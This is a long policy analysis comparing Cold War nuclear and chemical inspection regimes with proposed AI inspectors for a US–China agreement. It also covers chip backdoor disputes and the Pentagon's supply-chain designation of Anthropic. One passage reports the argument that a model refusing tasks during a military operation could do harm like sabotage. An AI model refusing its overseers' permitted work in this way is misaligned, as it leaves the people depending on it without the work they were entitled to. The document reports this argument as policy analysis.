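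### Why Moscow held out

The explanation closest to what Soviet diplomats themselves said is that secrecy was a military asset. Hidden bases are harder to attack, and the Open Skies episode had shown that an inspection plan could also provide intelligence on targets. Soviet reactions to particular methods fit this explanation well. Scoville observed that at the 1958 conference the Soviet side resisted sampling flights over its territory, large numbers of foreign observers, and radio equipment that might have had intelligence uses. In August 1960 it was willing to have 15 permanent control posts on its soil, but only three inspections a year. Inspections would let a rival choose which sites to visit, while the posts would stay where the Soviet Union had agreed to put them.

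American officials gave Moscow further reason for suspicion. Burr and Montford found that Washington valued inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers", in Eisenhower's words. Kennedy assured Khrushchev that he would keep a test ban separate from intelligence gathering, but Khrushchev had no way to verify that assurance.

Khrushchev may also have been hiding weakness. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." This is the most direct evidence of his own reasoning, though he wrote it years later. The fear of being found weak also helps explain why generous terms made so little difference, because a government with that fear has reason to worry about anything inspectors might happen to see, whatever promises are made about their behavior. The British Admiralty had the same fear about its stocks in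 1932.

The number of inspections the Soviet Union would accept went from three to none and back to three. Bargaining and the state of relations explain these changes better than either kind of secrecy does, because the facts worth hiding had not changed that much. The Soviet Union withdrew its consent during the Berlin crisis and renewed it when Khrushchev wanted a settlement after the Cuban missile crisis. SIPRI also warns that both governments made proposals they knew the other would reject, in order to shift the blame.

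The Soviet Union may have resisted inspection simply because it wanted to go on testing. Its military pressed Khrushchev to resume, and Jacobson and Stein think he may have decided to do so by late 1960. On 9 September 1961 Moscow rejected a ban on atmospheric tests because the ban permitted underground ones. The ban would also have cut short a series of tests that Moscow had begun eight days earlier.

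A plan to test in secret is a weaker explanation for Soviet resistance in the earlier years. Many members of the US delegation went to the 1958 conference suspecting such a plan, but according to Scoville, the Western representatives who discussed the question there changed their minds. He saw no sign of one, partly because the Soviets pressed for a network sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton tests. A government that planned small secret tests would have preferred a less sensitive network. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted to test, arguing in April 1963 that only energetic testing in all environments could keep the United States ahead.

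Most of this evidence comes from American files, so any ranking of the explanations is tentative. Fear of exposure is probably the best explanation for why the Soviet Union never offered more than three inspections, and its wish to test explains much of the withdrawal in 1961. The failure to compromise in 1963 also had American causes.

### Did the United States ask for more than it needed?

American experts had already produced figures lower than the 20 inspections their negotiators were requesting in April 1960. That month, Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Congress that a network with 21 posts in the Soviet Union, but none outside the three nuclear powers, would leave 53 Soviet events unidentified each year. If 30 percent of them qualified for inspection, there would be at most 16 visits. Extending the network worldwide would reduce the maximum to 8, and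 adding four Soviet posts instead would reduce it to 6.

The alarming data of January 1959 also turned out to be misleading. Burr and Montford say the data wrongly suggested that the experts had seriously understated the problem. A Romanian delegate exploited this in March 1963, quoting American politicians who spoke of a "monumental error" and of calculations based on earthquake records from 1932 to 1936.

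A month later the Czechoslovak delegate quoted Senator Hubert Humphrey, who supported a test ban, and Rusk, who had told the Senate that American detection was "better than can be revealed" (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Nineteenth Meeting*, 1963). This secrecy was awkward for Washington, which was asking Moscow to accept a number while withholding some of the evidence behind it.

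But Humphrey claimed only that fewer inspections would be enough, not that none were needed. Kuznetsov himself had implied that some events would remain unidentified. Dean wanted a reserve of inspections because, with only two or three a year, the United States would never dare to use the last one, and using the first would start an argument about the rest.

The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, a student editorial from March 1963, held that the difference between three and seven could not matter to either country. A simple calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose a government hides five tests in a year among its unidentified events, and inspectors choose which events to visit at random. Using the lowest and highest of Latter's Soviet totals, the chance that they visit the site of at least one test would be:

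| Unidentified events, including the five tests | With 3 visits | With 7 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 92% |
| 53 | 26% | 52% |

Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious events, which would raise these figures, but they might reach the right place and still find nothing. After the 1960 hearings, several members of Congress concluded that a visit had almost no chance of producing proof. If they were right, seven visits would have provided little more evidence than three, and either number would have been useful mainly as a deterrent.

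The United States therefore had technical reasons to want some inspections and to prefer seven over three, but the science did not establish seven as the minimum. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the country would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one. But Kennedy also had to consider the Senate, where a lower number would have been harder to defend.

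### How far the comparison with AI goes

In both the test-ban talks and the proposals for AI inspection, remote or automatic monitoring settles most questions but leaves some that only closer access can answer. The Soviet Union accepted the monitoring more readily than the closer access. Daley's agreement has the same weak point, because the secretariat asks for managed access only when the records look wrong, which is when relations are likely to be at their worst. Its negotiators could learn from 1963 by agreeing on the number and terms of such visits at the same time. A host might also accept a quota for visits to undeclared sites more readily than an open-ended right to inspect.

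The black boxes show that rivals could at least design a machine with protections for both sides, and parts of that design would also work for an AI inspector. A host could demand a copy of everything the inspector sends out, much as the outside recorder would have copied the seismic data. The verifying party could ask to run known test cases through the inspector, as Kennedy wanted to do with portable seismometers.

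The protection against spying would be harder to reproduce with an AI inspector. A seismometer records only ground movement, so its sealed record could contain little else of value. An AI inspector would read code and job logs, and a sealed memory that foreign technicians collected eight times a year could hold a laboratory's training methods. Checking the inspector's outgoing reports would not reveal what it had stored, so the host would need to be able to block the memory's removal or examine it first.

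Location makes the problem worse for AI than it was for the test ban. Most suspicious earthquakes would have occurred away from military bases, and the host could exclude any base inside the search area. An AI inspector has to check the data center itself, which may hold both the evidence of compliance and the host's secrets. Excluding part of it could keep the inspector from seeing chips that must be accounted for.

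The 1963 treaty was possible because the two sides could drop the part of the ban they could not verify from outside and still have a useful agreement. AI has no obvious equivalent to this partial ban. Governments could use satellites to verify a limit on building large data centers, but the use of existing chips would go unchecked. Training also leaves less evidence than a nuclear test, which deposits radioactive material that a drilling team can find later. A developer can delete its logs and move a trained model elsewhere.

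## Was foreign inspection accepted later, and was it used for spying?

The Soviet Union kept refusing arms inspectors for more than twenty years after the test-ban treaty. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that Soviet negotiators cited espionage when they rejected inspectors in the talks that led to the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. The United States got that agreement only by dropping its demand for inspectors, according to Shearer's *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (1985). An official who sent Shearer's study to the director of the CIA in August 1985 called the Soviet Union "neurotic about secrecy" and questioned why anyone would want an agreement that depended on inspecting it. By 1988, the Soviet Union had accepted inspection, and American inspectors were living outside one of its missile factories.

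### Why Moscow changed its mind

The Soviet Union agreed in principle to intrusive inspection at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Mikhail Gorbachev, its leader since March 1985, regarded the arms race as dangerous and ruinous for the Soviet economy. In December 1987, he and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated Soviet and American land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers.

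The treaty also removed the Pershing II missiles that the United States had begun stationing in West Germany in late 1983, and Gorbachev badly wanted them gone. Soviet leaders believed these missiles could destroy their command centers almost without warning. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, quote him calling them "a gun pressed to our temple". To get rid of them, he accepted much larger cuts than the United States did. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington.

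Gorbachev also overruled his generals. In April 1987 he agreed to give up the SS-23, a new missile whose range the Soviet military considered too short for the treaty to cover, and he kept the chief of the general staff out of the discussion. The defense minister called the concession a "state crime". When a West German amateur pilot landed a small plane in central Moscow that May, Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the minister. This dispute was over a missile, not inspectors, but it shows how much depended on one leader.

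Secrecy had probably lost some of its value too. Khrushchev had feared that inspectors would discover how weak his forces were, but by the 1980s American satellites had been photographing Soviet launchers for two decades. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, mentions a belief among American experts that satellites had greatly reduced what the Soviet military gained from secrecy. Dewey distrusted Moscow's new position and saw no sign in the negotiations that it would accept meaningful inspection, but the two sides signed the treaty less than four months later.

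### Washington asks for less

In the spring of 1987, the American and Soviet governments were discussing inspections anywhere at any time. Historians disagree about who proposed them. The National Security Archive says Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting the proposal, while Savranskaya and Blanton say Moscow introduced the principle in late March. Newspaper reports from that August support the Archive's version, because they say the Reagan administration had long demanded surprise inspections.

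On 24 August 1987 the administration cut back its inspection demands. It now wanted short-notice visits to only a handful of sites chosen in advance, and no longer asked to station inspectors at missile factories. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* said the main reason was opposition from US intelligence agencies and European allies. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy wanted to ban surprise inspections at places where Soviet visitors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany objected to inspections near their own sensitive bases.

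Some hard-liners had supported the original demand because they expected Moscow to reject it, according to Time. "Nobody thought seriously about what the impact on us would be," Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association told the magazine.

The administration gave another reason in public. Moscow had just agreed to eliminate all the missiles instead of letting each side keep 100 warheads, and officials argued in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* that a total ban was easier to police. Both reasons probably mattered. The demand for a factory post returned in the final treaty because the Soviet Union was going to keep building a similar missile, which suggests that officials had dropped it because they believed the factory would close. The demand for surprise visits to undeclared sites never returned, although missiles could still be hidden there under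 a ban.

The treaty allowed short-notice inspections only at sites where the banned missiles were or had been. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* explains that this limit protected other forces and sensitive intelligence facilities. American teams still visited 133 Soviet facilities in the first 60 days, according to the National Academies' *Challenges for the 1990s*. But the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* acknowledged that the treaty could not guarantee that no missile was hidden on Soviet territory.

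The reversal continued in the talks on long-range weapons. In December 1987 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev offered inspections to count the bombs on each bomber, and the American negotiator Paul Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that." A government that demands access to a rival's data centers could meet the same resistance from its own security agencies. Washington and Beijing would each be wise to test any proposed AI inspector on their own clusters before asking the other to accept it.

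### The posts at Votkinsk and Magna

The factory post was necessary because the plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled a similar missile, the SS-25, which it allowed. Their first stages were similar, as were the canisters and railcars that carried them. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters in the SS-20 and 3.07 meters in the SS-25.

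According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the United States and the Soviet Union each had an inspection post at one of the other's plants. The United States had no comparable missile in production, so it reciprocated by opening to Soviet inspectors a plant at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

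| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| First team, July 1988 | 24 Americans | 21 Soviets |
| Maximum staff | 30 | 30 |
| Duration | Up to 13 years, day and night | The same |
| What inspectors could do | Weigh, measure and X-ray railcars; look inside eight missile canisters a year | Stop, measure and weigh vehicles above a set size |
| What they could not do | Enter the plant | Enter the plant |

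The hosts controlled almost everything else. American officials checked the Soviet monitoring buildings at the airport before letting them through. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse at Votkinsk, wrote that 30 people lived on about two and a half acres, had to request permission to leave 24 hours ahead, and always had an escort. In Utah, the head of the American inspection agency promised that escorts would make sure the Soviet inspectors "do what they have to, but no more", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Magna also shows that a private company can host a rival country's inspectors, though this one built missiles for the government.

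The X-ray scanner, called CargoScan, caused the only major dispute of the first three years. It measured the length and diameter of the second stage without opening the canister. Soviet negotiators had proposed that the Americans use imaging devices, but the Soviet side still had to approve the scanner, its technical documents and its operating procedures. In February 1990 Soviet officials raised concerns about how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes, how both sides would run the scanner and whether the X-rays were safe.

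On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviet side refused to let the Americans scan it. The railcar stood in a building in the American compound for eight days. On 9 March the plant shipped it, followed by two more, all unscanned. The Americans measured the railcars by hand and had the first canister opened, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. According to the Federation of American Scientists, experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on technical changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the scanner. The scanner was working by the end of March, about twenty months after the inspectors had arrived.

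The argument over the tapes would probably recur over an AI inspector's memory. The canister openings would be a useful model for negotiators because they gave the Americans another way to check when the scanner was unavailable, while the annual limit kept the host's exposure small. An AI agreement could likewise allow a fixed number of manual checks for when the host has suspended the inspector or the two sides are still arguing about it.

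### Inspection on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, comes closer to the "anywhere" inspections that Washington had backed away from. A member can request a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory, declared or not. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends the inspectors. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

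Managed access makes this tolerable for the host by letting it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for the chemicals in question. The host can also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

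Some of these protections would work well in a data center. The rule on samples is like an information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and shows only a simple result. Random selection would suit a hall with thousands of similar racks of chips. If 5 percent of the racks were running undeclared work, inspectors who picked 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that was, though they would still have to recognize the work. But logging off the computers would defeat an inspection meant to find out what they are doing.

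No member appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW has instead investigated reported chemical attacks in Syria through fact-finding missions. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that states do not use challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. An accuser also risks embarrassment, because a host that has moved the evidence can claim that the inspectors found it innocent. Governments have rehearsed challenge inspections at their own sites, but a rehearsal cannot show how much managed access would protect secrets during a hostile inspection, or how likely it would be to expose a determined cheat.

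Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns in computing should trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Daley's secretariat could work this way if its rules required it to request managed access whenever unconfirmed chip-hours passed a set number. If each government could block the request, the right to request access would probably go unused, as it has under the chemical treaty.

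### What US intelligence did in Iraq

The best-documented case of spying through an inspection body comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission called UNSCOM to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent the commission many of its experts and much of its equipment. Iraq concealed so much that UNSCOM began intercepting Iraqi communications, with help from foreign intelligence agencies, to locate the weapons.

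The United States also used the commission for its own purposes. In January 1999 US officials told American newspapers that American spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams. That March *The Washington Post*, citing US government employees and documents, described a three-year operation. UNSCOM watched some Iraqi sites with cameras that sent pictures through relay stations. The newspaper reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they hid antennas inside that could pick up Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas.

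How Washington used the information is less clear. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, and critics such as Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, alleged that intelligence from the inspections had helped the two countries choose targets. US officials maintained that the intelligence work had supported the search for weapons. How much senior UN staff knew is also disputed.

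Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it was at least partly right. Iraq had also lied to the inspectors about its weapons programs, so a host's complaint about espionage can be sincere and also serve its interests. After the bombing, Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments.

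The relay stations are the most worrying precedent for an AI inspector. The cameras worked as intended, but the spying took place in equipment that seemed only to carry their signals. A host would therefore have to examine the inspector's power supply, network cards and casing as carefully as the model itself. UNSCOM did not know about the spying, so a neutral international owner would be poor protection if one government supplied and maintained the hardware.

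Iraq had no inspectors in the United States, so it could not retaliate in kind. At Votkinsk, a similar US operation would have put the American post at risk and invited Soviet spying at Magna. Reciprocity may explain why the INF posts led to arguments about procedure but no known spying scandal, although successful espionage could also have stayed secret. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have this safeguard, but smaller countries that host chips and have no inspectors of their own would lack it.

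### Iran and the IAEA

Much less evidence supports Iran's accusations against the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. Iranian officials accused the agency of passing information to Israel and of giving the attackers a pretext by censuring Iran the day before the war began. The agency did censure Iran, but no public evidence has confirmed that it passed information to Israel. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

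By its own account, the IAEA has a good record on confidentiality. Baker quotes an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of unauthorized disclosure since 1970, and no complaint about one from any inspected government. The claim about complaints is now out of date. The claim about disclosures may still be true, but it comes from the IAEA, whose reputation depends on it.

By late 2026 Iran was relying mainly on a different argument. It told the agency that inspection talks could not resume while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The threat was credible, since the United States and Israel had struck Iran again that February. Iran also complained about a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and asked the agency to keep what it knew confidential.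 Iran's ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the lapse in monitoring confuses the victim with the aggressor, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

Western governments reject this. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November and pointed out that the agency saw no technical obstacle to a visit. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called access "Iran's legal obligation" in Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). On 30 November, Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reported that Iran's atomic energy chief had again refused.

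Neither side disputes that inspectors have been shut out of the bombed sites. Since June 2025 they have visited only the Bushehr power plant, and the agency cannot verify what happened to about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. It also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began.

Iran may be using the threat as an excuse to hide its uranium. But an attacker could also use a report on what survived the bombing to find the remaining targets, even if every inspector was honest and no secret leaked. Open Skies posed the same problem for the Soviet Union in 1955. An AI inspector that disclosed only a verdict would reduce the problem, but a government would still have to declare where its data centers were, and it might refuse if it feared an attack on them.

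### Who inspects whom

These cases are a small part of the record. Researchers at Uppsala University compiled data on 99 ways of verifying compliance in agreements from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by who does the inspecting.

| | Two-party agreements | Agreements among more states |
|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
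| An international body inspects | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |

International bodies also carry out 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenging a suspect state, but only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall. Chennery and colleagues conclude that institutional credibility matters most when relations are hostile. These figures count the mechanisms that treaties provide for, whether or not anyone uses them. A right to inspect in the chemical treaty, for example, went unused for decades.

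Similarly, international bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The IAEA has cameras and seals at nuclear plants, and the organization that monitors nuclear tests has a worldwide network of 337 facilities. Pairs of rivals have relied on satellites instead. All ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with a state's own remote monitoring are in two-party agreements.

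A foreign-trusted AI inspector in the reference case would therefore be unusual, because it would be a remote monitor inside the host's facilities, and two rivals with an inspection agreement have nearly always sent their own people. Daley's jointly governed secretariat would bring the arrangement closer to the international model, but its two members could deadlock whenever they disagreed.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is. The highest scores went to two US–Russian treaties on long-range weapons (59 and 57), the INF Treaty (54) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (49). The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scored 19. The paper attributes the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. This explanation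 fits the US–Russian treaties well but not the Iran deal, under which only Iran opened its nuclear sites. Iran accepted inspection in return for relief from sanctions, so a large enough reward can apparently replace symmetry.

### Does AI meet the same conditions?

Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying rules on large training runs would be no harder than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control. States have let inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuge designs. Under New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Baker also estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less.

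This optimism depends on secure ways to check chips without exposing the data and software on them, which Baker assumes someone will develop but which do not yet exist. The soft cover worked because the treaty limited the number of warheads and their design was irrelevant. Counting chips is similar, but deciding whether a computing job is training a model is more like finding out what is under the cover, and an AI inspector would have to look at it on the verifying party's behalf.

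The reward is also smaller than it was in 1987. Gorbachev got rid of missiles that he thought could destroy his government within minutes, while Daley's agreement offers each side only a warning. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a less valuable agreement needs closer monitoring, because the host has less to lose if it cheats. A treaty that stopped a development both governments feared would give them more reason to accept inspectors, but each would also give up more by joining.

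There may also be little time to develop AI inspections. Inspection of nuclear weapons grew in stages, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their more important long-range ones. After it emerged in 1991 that Iraq had been working on a bomb in buildings next to those IAEA inspectors visited, governments negotiated access for the agency to many more sites at 24 hours' notice. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so the inspection rules would need constant revision. Baker advises starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly, which would at least give security agencies some experience with inspectors while little is at stake.

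Negotiators would also need permission from other countries. The INF Treaty had only two parties, but *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that inspections on allied territory required the consent of the countries hosting the missiles. American and Chinese companies run data centers abroad, and each host country would have its own secrets to protect.

AI has no full equivalent of the factory gate. A missile has to leave the factory before an army can use it, and it is too big to hide in ordinary traffic. New chips also have to enter a data center through a door, so inspectors outside could count them without seeing what the chips do. But a trained model can be sent out over the same cables as customers' data, or be used inside the building.

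## How do Washington and Beijing treat AI technology that a rival could influence?

Neither the United States nor China appears to have published a policy on AI inspectors. But both have had to decide how to handle chips and models that an outsider might be able to control, and those decisions are the best available guide to how they would react to an inspector the other side trusts.

### What the two governments say

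In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China asked countries that supply AI products abroad to respect the buyer's sovereignty and obey its laws, and opposed the use of AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs. It also supported talks at the United Nations on an international body to govern AI. Beijing therefore seems to object to foreign control it has not agreed to, rather than to international rules as such. It has already agreed, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, to let international inspectors into its chemical plants.

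The US government opposes international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control AI centrally. President Trump maintained that position when he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026. He warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

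Yet the day before Kratsios spoke, Trump had proposed something close to an AI inspector. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not say who would build it or whether it would examine American laboratories. Washington does not appear to have published a design since.

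In 2001, governments were close to agreeing on inspections under the biological weapons ban, but the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would endanger its biodefense work and companies' secrets. That objection would also apply to an AI that worked inside laboratories, but not to one that analyzed trade records and scientific publications from outside.

Trump's offer and Kratsios's speech are consistent if Washington objects to international institutions with power over AI, but not to using AI to check on other countries. If so, Washington might find the jointly governed secretariat in Daley's agreement harder to accept than the inspector.

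### The H20 dispute

The American company Nvidia designed the H20 AI chip for the Chinese market, to stay within US export limits. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited laws on network security, data security and personal information, and asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting evidence, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

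Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the Chinese regulator's notice, which gave two reasons for concern. American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking and location features, and American AI experts had said the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Both reasons concern what the United States might want or be able to do. The notice included no test results showing that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely.

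Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its chips contained backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a company post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hidden control is a weakness that hostile actors will exploit, whoever put it there. He cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, a US National Security Agency design that offered strong encryption but kept a way in for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users lost confidence in it.

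Nvidia had an interest in denying the allegation because it wanted to sell the chip in China. But the regulator had asked for something very hard to provide, because testing cannot fully rule out a hidden function in a complex chip. The supplier of an AI inspector would face the same demand about both its hardware and its model.

Reber was also answering Congress, where a bipartisan group had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* explains that the bill would require chipmakers to add technology that shows when someone has moved chips abroad illegally, and leaves open further measures such as remote kill switches. The bill was still a proposal when the Chinese regulator treated calls for such tracking as a reason to distrust the H20.

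This kind of location check closely resembles one that researchers have proposed for verifying AI agreements, which estimates a chip's location from the delay in its replies. The American bill would let Washington track chips in China without Beijing's consent and give Beijing nothing in return, whereas under an agreement both governments would study the mechanism before consenting to it, and both would be subject to it. That might change Beijing's mind, but American negotiators would still be asking for a function that a Chinese regulator has publicly called a security risk.

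Reber did accept features such as remote wipe on a phone, because they are optional and the user controls them. An inspector that the host could switch off might reassure the host in the same way. The inspector would still be useful to the verifying party if every shutdown were visible from outside and any unexplained shutdown led to managed access.

### Foreign models in America, and American models abroad

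In the United States, suspicion extends to models as well as chips. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights (the parameters that determine how a model behaves). According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs found that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. The chairs called this a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

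A company that downloads a model can run it on its own machines, where the developer can no longer change it or switch it off. The two committee chairs still considered the Chinese models too risky for sensitive uses. This is discouraging for AI inspection, because a fixed model running on the host's own hardware would be one of the safest designs. Some members of Congress would probably oppose it anyway if a Chinese company had trained the model. However, the report represents the chairs' views, not government policy.

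In June 2024, the US Commerce Department banned the sale of antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Antivirus software is a fairly close parallel to an AI inspector because it can read files throughout a computer and send information back to its maker. The department based the ban largely on what Moscow could force the company to do, such as hand over data or send out malicious updates.

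Washington might also be reluctant to supply an inspector. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the planned US–China talks, describes how the Commerce Department used export-control law in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, because officials feared that adversaries could get around its safeguards. Chinese experts certifying an American inspector would need far deeper access than an ordinary user, probably including the model's weights. The United States could offer an older or smaller model if it was good enough for the job.

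### The Anthropic designation

The Pentagon has also treated an American company's influence over its own model as a threat. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage or spy on military systems.

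A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A developer decides in training what its model will refuse to do, and a refusal during a military operation could do as much harm as sabotage. This argument does not depend on any link to a foreign power.

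A federal court in California had reached a different conclusion in August, finding that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Other evidence suggests the quarrel was partly political. In April 2026 the White House forced out the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI models, four days into the job. According to Asia Society, it did so because he had worked at Anthropic.

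The appeals court's reasoning would be a problem for any AI inspector in the United States. The Pentagon objects to an American company's influence over a model, so it is unlikely to welcome a model whose behavior China had helped determine.

But the Pentagon wanted Claude to carry out military work, whereas an inspector would only observe and report. The ruling also concerned suppliers to the military, not what the government may accept in a treaty. The precedent is therefore most relevant to clusters that run defense work.

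Each of these disputes raises a different question about how to design an inspector.

| Technology | Who might influence it | Official response | Question for an AI inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 chip | Nvidia or the US government | China demanded evidence about backdoors | Can the host check the hardware? |
| Chinese downloadable models | The developer, before release | Two House chairs urged limits on their use | Who trained the model? |
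| Claude | Anthropic | The Pentagon designated the company a risk | Who can change the model's behavior? |

A jointly built inspector that neither side could alter alone would address the second and third questions reasonably well. The first is harder to address, though some proposals would not require hardware that both sides trust.

### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to their reliance on generalist diplomats and White House staff instead of institutions with technical expertise and authority over frontier models.

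Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 led to a new dialogue. China announced it as a formal result of the summit, but the United States issued no matching statement at first. Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides signed nothing on AI that month.

The talks became more specific in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Bessent spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" but presented the proposal as a communication channel, not a treaty.

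Trump and Xi approved a version of this in Washington later that week. They established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's State Council published almost the same wording, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares with the American text. The main difference was that the American text used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text used "AI".

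Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups it created.

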